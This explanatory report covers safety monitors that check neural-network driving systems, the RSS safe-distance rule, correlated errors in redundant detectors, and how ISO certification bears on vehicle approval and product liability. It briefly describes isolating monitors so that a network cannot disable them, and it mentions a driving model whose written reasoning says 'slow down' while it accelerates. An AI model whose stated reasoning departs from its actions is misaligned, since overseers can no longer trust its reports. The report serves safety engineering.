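A safety monitor can make up for an unproven network only against dangers that the monitor can detect without the network's help. Proving a pedestrian detector safe is very hard, so designers let a complex network generate driving commands and place a much simpler monitor between it and the brakes and steering. The monitor checks each command and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. Engineers call this design "doer/checker" or "commander-monitor".

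Aircraft already use safety monitors. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, reports that the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

### How the safety requirement splits

Suppose a Level 3 car has an ASIL D requirement not to drive into an obstacle in its lane. ISO 26262 lets engineers split this requirement into QM(D) for the network and D(D) for the monitor. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, describes a similar proposal, in which a simple "safety cage" takes the higher ASIL and the complex control function needs only ordinary quality management.

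The monitor has to meet the whole requirement alone, because a QM element doesn't count toward it under ISO 26262. The carmaker then has to prove several things about the monitor.

The monitor must reject every dangerous proposal early enough for the simple controller to keep the system safe. Chow and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, a general form of the design, in which engineers define a "recovery region", the set of states from which the simple controller can still do this. The shuttle in the ISO/PAS 8800 example needs 26 metres to react and stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, so rejecting a dangerous proposal 20 metres from a pedestrian at that speed would be too late.

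The network must also be unable to disable the monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) separates the learned software from the monitor on one computer using a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts), and tests the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. A safety island with its own memory and power gives a stronger separation.

The monitor's fallback has to be safe too. A monitor typically brakes when it rejects the network's proposal, but full braking on a motorway is also an ASIL D hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a research system that checks planned paths before the car follows them and brakes if none passes. The paper acknowledges that this braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a checked path.

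Finally, the monitor must be small enough to verify. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose mathematical proof took 25 to 30 person-years.

A monitor that passes all this satisfies only ISO 26262. It can still miss a pedestrian its sensor can't detect. ISO 21448 covers such failures, but it has no integrity levels to split between the network and the monitor, so the carmaker has to show that the two together meet the acceptance criterion.

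### What a monitor can check

| Check | Example of a rejection | What the monitor needs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | A pedestrian "moves" 20 metres between two frames | The network's output over time | Errors that look normal |
| Agreement between sensors | The camera reports a clear lane, the radar an obstacle | A second sensor | Objects that both sensors miss |
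| Safe distance | The car is too close for its speed | Positions and speeds of other road users | Anyone missing from that list |
| Confidence or unfamiliar input | The image looks unlike the training data | The network's scores or internal values | Confident mistakes |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Heavy rain, or a road outside the permitted area | A rain sensor, clock, map and position | Dangers inside the domain |

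Plausibility checks require little computation. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) mentions using them against "ghost" vehicles, nonexistent vehicles reported by the sensors. In the Tempe crash, a simple rule could have treated the object's changing label as a reason to slow down. But if the network misses a person, as with the woman in the black coat, a plausibility check won't catch the error, because the output looks plausible.

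Confidence checks are meant to catch such omissions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when a detector has missed a person and rejects the image. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs without the monitor, and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted. The gain was smaller on pictures with bad weather, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs raised the figure for everyday photographs to only about 65%, barely better than no check. Detectors evidently miss many people in ordinary pictures.

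These results are for a setting that wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless images. At 30 frames a second, that would be more than one false rejection every second, so a car couldn't brake for each one. It would have to wait for several rejections in a row, which would delay braking.

ODD checks depend least on the network, because they can use a rain sensor or a map. In NVIDIA's example, sudden heavy rain impairs the sensors, and the system hands control to the driver or, if the danger is significant, comes to a safe stop. Such a check can't cover everything inside the domain, such as a lane closure too recent to appear on the map.

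### The safe-distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the best-known rules for judging a planned movement, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance chips and software. No car can rule out every crash, since other cars may box it in and hit it, so RSS aims only to keep the car from causing one. It expresses five rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way if others don't give it, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

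For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes at b_max, its hardest plausible braking. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time, and only then brakes at b_min, the least braking it guarantees.

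Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose both cars travel at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres.

Once the gap is shorter than that, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

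The assumed values decide how usable the rule is:

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 39 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| Rear car guarantees only 5 m/s² | 55 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 95 m |

If a car kept a 95-metre gap on a busy motorway, other drivers would constantly move into it. If the proof assumes gentler braking than the car ahead can manage, though, it no longer holds when that car stops hard.

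The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds are correct. If the front car is actually travelling at 25 metres per second and the rear car's perception reports 30, the safe gap is 56 metres, but the monitor accepts a gap of 39. The monitor also cannot check the gap to a car or pedestrian that perception misses. *Argus* (2025) notes that some earlier systems for correcting planned paths also assumed perfect perception.

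### Why a simple monitor falls short

Chow and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), "honest" (intervening only when necessary) and sound (preventing collisions across a wide range of typical conditions). They conclude that a conventional monitor can't be all three, because being both honest and sound takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can fully verify.

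Conventional emergency braking, which often relies on radar, isn't sound because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. An RSS monitor can be honest and sound, but it gets its list of road users from the car's full perception system, which can't be verified.

Their example of the trade-off is lidar in snow, where snowflakes reflect some of the laser pulses. A simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the points are close to the car would stop it for snow on an empty road. If the threshold were 90%, the monitor could let the car hit a motorcycle, which covers only a small part of the view.

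Even a low false-alarm rate per check can cause frequent false braking. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second and wrongly orders braking once in a million checks would brake falsely about once every 28 hours, or every 2,800 km at 100 km/h. The carmaker in the low-sun example allowed one false braking per million kilometres, so this monitor's rate would be about 360 times the limit.

Chow and colleagues propose a way around the conflict, in which the network finds the evidence and the monitor only checks it. To drive on, the main system must submit a certificate with lidar points that show a clear path ahead. The sensor signs each point so that the network can't invent it. The main system can use any method, however complex, to filter out the snow. The monitor then checks that the points cover the lane densely enough and lie beyond the stopping distance.

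The test used a one-tenth-scale car with confetti as snow, so the approach is far from proven on a road. The lidar also remains in the trusted part of the system, and proof of an empty lane doesn't cover a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to step out. But the approach is a strong answer for stationary obstacles, because the safety argument for those no longer depends on the network recognising anything.

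### Do separate networks make separate mistakes?

A more common approach is to give the monitor its own sensors and network. If each network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested whether pairs of neural networks make independent errors. The networks were trained to recognise handwritten letters and small colour photographs. The study measured the correlation between the errors in each pair, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the networks always fail together. Pairs with the same training data reached 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Separate data lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. A special training objective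 could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

If two networks each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their failures (not the response time). The table uses p = 1 in 1,000.

| Correlation | Both networks fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.16 | 1 in 6,200 |
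| 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 |

If the correlation between the two networks' failures is 0.58, the second network removes less than half the failures. Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the benefit by a factor of eleven. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so using two networks doesn't avoid the long test distances.

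Those networks were tiny, and their tasks were unrelated to driving. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran well-known object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector gave the right result for 80.6% of the objects. With five different detectors, at least one was right for 95.6%, and all five were wrong for the other 4.4%. If the five had failed independently, each at the first one's error rate, all of them would have been wrong for only about 0.03%.

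Here the architecture did matter. In pairs of detectors from the same family, at least one was right in about 85% of cases, compared with 93% for the best mixed pair. The result probably differs from that of Gottschalk and colleagues because they had only added one layer to a small network.

The five detectors were all correct on only 62.8% of objects, so the voting rule matters a great deal. If one detection is enough, the system reports more pedestrians who aren't there, and if all five must agree, it misses more real ones. Majority voting gave a mean average precision of 0.559, below the 0.588 of the best single detector.

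Different kinds of sensor should help more, because darkness affects a camera but not a lidar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera network and a lidar network on 187,544 objects from real drives. Within 10 metres, the camera network missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar network 15.6%. Both networks missed the same 5.2%, compared with 2.9% if their errors were independent. The correlation was about 0.16, much lower than for two networks with the same kind of input. Over all distances it rose to about 0.40, partly because distant objects are hard for both.

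The shuttle's safety calculation assumed that its lidar finds 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. In these data, the lidar network found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera network missed, and 43% of those 30 to 50 metres away. These figures are for single moments and include partly hidden objects, while the shuttle has many frames to find each person. Even so, a carmaker would need strong evidence to assume 99%.

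Sensors can also fail together because of what they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that delays or freezes sensor data before the car combines it, and to calibration errors, which shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. A camera misaligned by one degree places a pedestrian 50 metres away almost a metre to the side of their true position.

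Retraining can change the overlap too. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors in a test and the monitor catches 90, so 10 remain. After retraining, the network makes only 40, but the monitor catches just 25 of them because the errors that were easy to catch are gone. That leaves 15 errors, so the car is more dangerous even though the network is safer. The carmaker therefore has to test the network and monitor together again after every update.

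### Limiting how strongly the car may act

A monitor can work without perception if it limits the car's actions. The steering limiter described earlier does this, and designers can limit false braking the same way.

Suppose a limiter lets a car at 130 km/h brake at no more than 3 m/s², and for no more than one second, unless the radar confirms an obstacle. A false alarm then slows the car by at most 11 km/h. A driver 36 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses only 3 metres of the gap in that time. If the car braked fully, that driver would need a gap of about 54 metres to avoid a collision. The limiter has to read only the braking request and a timer, so engineers can realistically develop it to ASIL D.

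The limiter is a drawback when the obstacle is real and the radar misses it. Full braking at 9 m/s² stops the car in 72 metres. Even if the limiter let the car keep braking at 3 m/s², it would need 217 metres. Like the steering limiter, this one makes sense only with an attentive driver. At Level 3, the car must be able to brake fully based on its own perception.

### When one model does the whole job

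Many of these checks need intermediate results, such as a list of detected objects. An end-to-end model, as NVIDIA describes it, takes in sensor data and directly produces the path the car should follow.

A modular system might give a woman in a black coat a detection score of 0.41, which engineers can log and test. An end-to-end model may have no such score. If it plans a path straight ahead, it may have missed her, or it may have predicted that she will wait at the kerb. Engineers then have no output they can use to test a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in 95% of frames". Developers can train the model to list objects as well, but that doesn't show that its path depends on the list.

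NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end model for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. Elsewhere, it calls the second system a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". This gives the monitor an object list again, and finding obstacles near a proposed path is easier than driving. But the second system's perception needs its own evidence under ISO 21448, and under ISO/PAS 8800 if it uses trained networks. If both systems read the same cameras, their errors are likely to overlap.

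Mobileye also proposes a three-part design in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, an undated company presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz. A "primary" system proposes, for example, where the lane is, a "guardian" judges whether the proposal is valid, and a "fallback" supplies the answer if it isn't. If each part fails independently 1 time in 1,000, the result is wrong at most about 3 times in a million, because two parts have to fail together. The measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues give little reason to expect that independence.

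Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue against relying on end-to-end models alone. A model trained to imitate drivers learns common behavior even when it is incorrect, so it may roll through stop signs as most people do. They also argue that a network trained on all sensors at once tends to rely on the ones that are easiest to learn from and makes poor use of the others. If so, fitting three kinds of sensor wouldn't by itself give the car three chances to notice a pedestrian. Their company, Mobileye, sells a competing design, and the presentation supports this second point with a simplified mathematical example. The point about imitation is stronger because it follows directly from the training method.

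Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning, which gives a monitor something else to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the manoeuvre a model describes with the path it produces. This can catch a model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then accelerates. But if the model fails to detect the pedestrian, the description and the path can agree, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

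## What legal weight does certification carry?

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary standards. The EU, the United States and China do not require a chip to have a safety certificate before the car containing it can be sold. But few carmakers could ignore the standards, because purchase contracts, vehicle approval rules and product liability law all give them some force.

Certification has its most direct legal effect through contracts. If a carmaker orders a chip rated ASIL B for random faults, the supplier must supply a chip that meets that rating, along with whatever evidence the contract lists, such as the FMEDA. If the FMEDA reports an SPFM of 92.7%, but a later review finds no basis for the assumed share of safe faults and puts the true figure at 85%, the carmaker can claim for breach of contract. A pedestrian injured by the car has no contract with either company and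 has to rely on other law.

### What approval authorities check

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a car needs type approval before it goes on sale. An authority certifies that the type meets the legal requirements. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), approval can cover a vehicle, a system, a component or a separate technical unit. Headlamps and tyres can have their own approvals because regulations set requirements for them. No regulation sets requirements for AI accelerators, so a chip's ISO 26262 certificate is a private document even when it comes from a testing company that also works for approval authorities.

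Many of the technical requirements come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the system safe with and without faults. The authority audits the explanation and has the car tested.

The UNECE text requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary SOTIF document that ISO has since replaced. The clause doesn't mention ISO/PAS 8800, so an assessor may judge a car that depends on a trained network without knowing the specification for such networks.

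Regulation 157 refers to ISO 26262 without mandating it, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The magazine assumes that following the standard will ensure compliance, which is reasonable for faults but not for the whole regulation, because the authority also has to test situations that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as an object that is hard to detect.

The authority checks the reaction to faults by simulating the failure of at least one unit, but not of several at once. A unit can be a whole computer, so the authority doesn't have to inject faults into the accelerator's compute array. The vendor's FMEDA and the outside assessment of it are therefore valuable evidence. The carmaker must also make sure its suppliers manage safety properly, and a chip maker's process certificate helps show this.

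UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. In the European Union, it applies only if a carmaker chooses to fit one. Its audit includes dangers from a fault-free system's "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", such as the failure of the network that scored the woman in the black coat at 0.41.

However, many of the requirements state only what the system "shall aim to" do. If the car fails such a requirement in a test, the manufacturer may explain why the car is still free from unreasonable risk. The driver stays responsible for controlling the car, and the regulation relies on the driver to compensate for the system's failures. The manufacturer must ensure that the system monitors the driver's attention and stops the car if the driver ignores the warnings.

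### Driverless vehicles in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to vehicles such as a driverless shuttle in a defined area. It separates functional safety from "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without a fault, including missed detections. EU law therefore covers SOTIF's subject, but the standard itself is not part of that law.

The manufacturer must show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Koopman imagines a fleet that saves lives on average but kills children at school crossings. Such a fleet could fail the second condition if school crossings are among the scenarios.

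The minimum tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a stop signal from an officer and roadworks marked with cones. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned the last two situations. A few successful runs of each test are weak evidence of reliability, so the case depends mostly on the manufacturer's own validation. The authority spot-checks the supporting argument.

The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, valid for at most three years. If the certificate lapses, the authority may withdraw the vehicle's approval. The regulation's template for the assessment report has entries for this certificate and for the cybersecurity and software update certificates, but none for a chip's functional safety certificate.

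Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance with the parking requirements, even if another company operates the system.

The EU AI Act treats AI safety components in cars as high-risk but leaves their regulation to vehicle law, so a carmaker doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector. However, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

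### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum in Geneva adopted its first general rules for automated driving systems, with a version under each of two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, under the 1958 treaty's version, once one member country approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

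The 1958 version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 62 members, blocking it would take 13 objections. The earliest it could enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027.

The new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and on-road monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is an assurance argument like the one in ISO/PAS 8800, but it covers the whole vehicle. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with a single performance limit. The benchmark is a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road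 for driverless vehicles* (2026). The ISO standards fit this approach because a team that has followed them already holds much of the evidence a safety case needs.

Regulators are still discussing how to treat suppliers and trained networks. In October 2026, Britain circulated a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on approving a driving system separately from the car. One audit could then serve several carmakers, but Britain warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The proposal concerns complete driving systems, not individual chips.

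Japan wants the group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end models, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposes audits of how companies manage their AI, which would avoid the need to reapprove every model update. This would suit companies that update their networks often, but monitoring after release would matter more, because an approved process can still produce a worse network.

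### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without approval from the regulator, NHTSA. The standards don't require ISO 26262 certification. Standard 127, on automatic emergency braking, checks perception indirectly through track tests that include pedestrians in the dark.

NHTSA's main power is to order a recall after sale, when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents because of a vehicle's design, construction or performance. "Performance" is broad enough to include the behavior a neural network has learned, and a car can need a recall even if it meets every federal standard. When a defective part is in several makes of car, the part's manufacturer also has to report it, so a chip maker can have recall duties of its own.

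The United States came closest to giving outside assessments a formal role with AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have asked for independent reviews of companies' safety evidence. NHTSA has withdrawn the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency now plans to seek comments on performance assessments for automated driving, but that is only the first step towards a rule.

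NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Possible topics include safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027. The global regulation doesn't change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country under the 1998 treaty decides whether to adopt all or part of it.

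### China's rules

China has adopted ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as recommended national standards, so they are voluntary there too. Binding duties for driver assistance come mainly from the government's conditions for putting a vehicle type on the market. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to test their systems thoroughly, monitor the driver's attention and register software updates before sending them out. Mandatory standards for cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

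China's ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and proposed that it take effect in 2027. The draft covers driver monitoring, functional safety and SOTIF. A separate mandatory standard for automated driving was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026 (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). This second standard includes standardised test scenarios, and China's delegate in Geneva said it builds on the global regulation with more detailed provisions.

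| Rules | Who checks before sale | Chip certificate | Who answers for what the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 | Approval authority | Not required, useful in the audit | Manufacturer while the system drives |
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | Approval authority | Not required, useful in the audit | Driver for controlling the car, manufacturer for the design |
| EU rules, driverless | Approval authority | Not required, useful in the audit | Manufacturer |
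| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Approval authority | Not required, useful in the safety case | Manufacturer |
| United States | Manufacturer | Irrelevant to federal certification, possible evidence later | Manufacturer for defects, driver too at Level 2 |
| China, Level 2 | Industry ministry | Not required, useful as supporting evidence | Driver for controlling the car, manufacturer for the product |

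### Product liability

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the car was defective. Neither approval nor an ISO certificate settles that question.

In a 2009 case about a BMW whose side airbags had fired without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must take all reasonable safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, and that following common industry practice is not enough. A carmaker that has followed ISO 26262 therefore has good evidence about how it dealt with malfunctions, but a claimant can still show that a safer design was available. A carmaker that ignored the standard would have to explain why its own method was as good.

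The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Cars that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive counts software as a product, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control.

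The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the car fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of Regulation 157 could trigger this presumption, but a breach of ISO 26262 alone would not, because the standard isn't mandatory. A court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This could help someone injured because an end-to-end model failed to detect them.

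Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. ISO/PAS 8800 makes the defence harder to use because its list of known weaknesses might include the defect, such as poor detection of people in dark coats at night, which would prove that the team had discovered it.

### When a carmaker ignores the assumptions of use

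Suppose a chip's safety manual requires an external voltage monitor and the carmaker leaves it out. A low supply voltage then corrupts the accelerator's output, and the car hits a pedestrian. Under the new directive, the pedestrian can claim from the carmaker, because the car was defective. The chip maker can argue that the car's design caused the defect, and the safety manual is its best evidence.

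The defence is weaker if the vendor advertised the chip for "ASIL D use cases" and mentioned the monitor only in a document that the customer received late. Courts consider how a manufacturer presents a product and which uses it should foresee, so they could find the chip itself defective. Both companies would then be liable to the pedestrian for the full amount and would have to divide the cost. A contract can govern that division but can't remove the pedestrian's claim.

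US liability law varies by state, but many courts protect the maker of a sound component unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the defective product. Technical advice alone usually does not remove that protection. A vendor that designs much of the customer's braking computer has a weaker defence than one that only supplies a chip and a manual.

If the carmaker met every assumption and the network still missed the pedestrian, the chip worked properly and its maker has little liability. The network's supplier may be liable along with the carmaker, because the EU directive also treats software as a component. NVIDIA could therefore be liable for its perception software after such a crash, even if it isn't liable for its chip.

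### Have courts or regulators relied on a chip certificate?

No published judgment or recall decision appears to have depended on a chip's ISO 26262 certificate. Approval authorities may have accepted such certificates as supporting evidence, but their detailed assessments are usually confidential.

Disputes that reach court often concern issues other than certification. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver two thirds responsible. It awarded about $243 million against the company, which said it would appeal. The case concerned how Tesla had designed and marketed its Autopilot driver assistance, and a certificate for the computer would not have resolved those questions.

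A certificate would matter more if a carmaker blamed a crash on a random hardware fault, or denied that there had been such a fault. But the FMEDA estimates how often these faults happen across many chips, so it can't show whether one happened in the car that crashed. The safety island's error log would be more useful, if the car had saved it.
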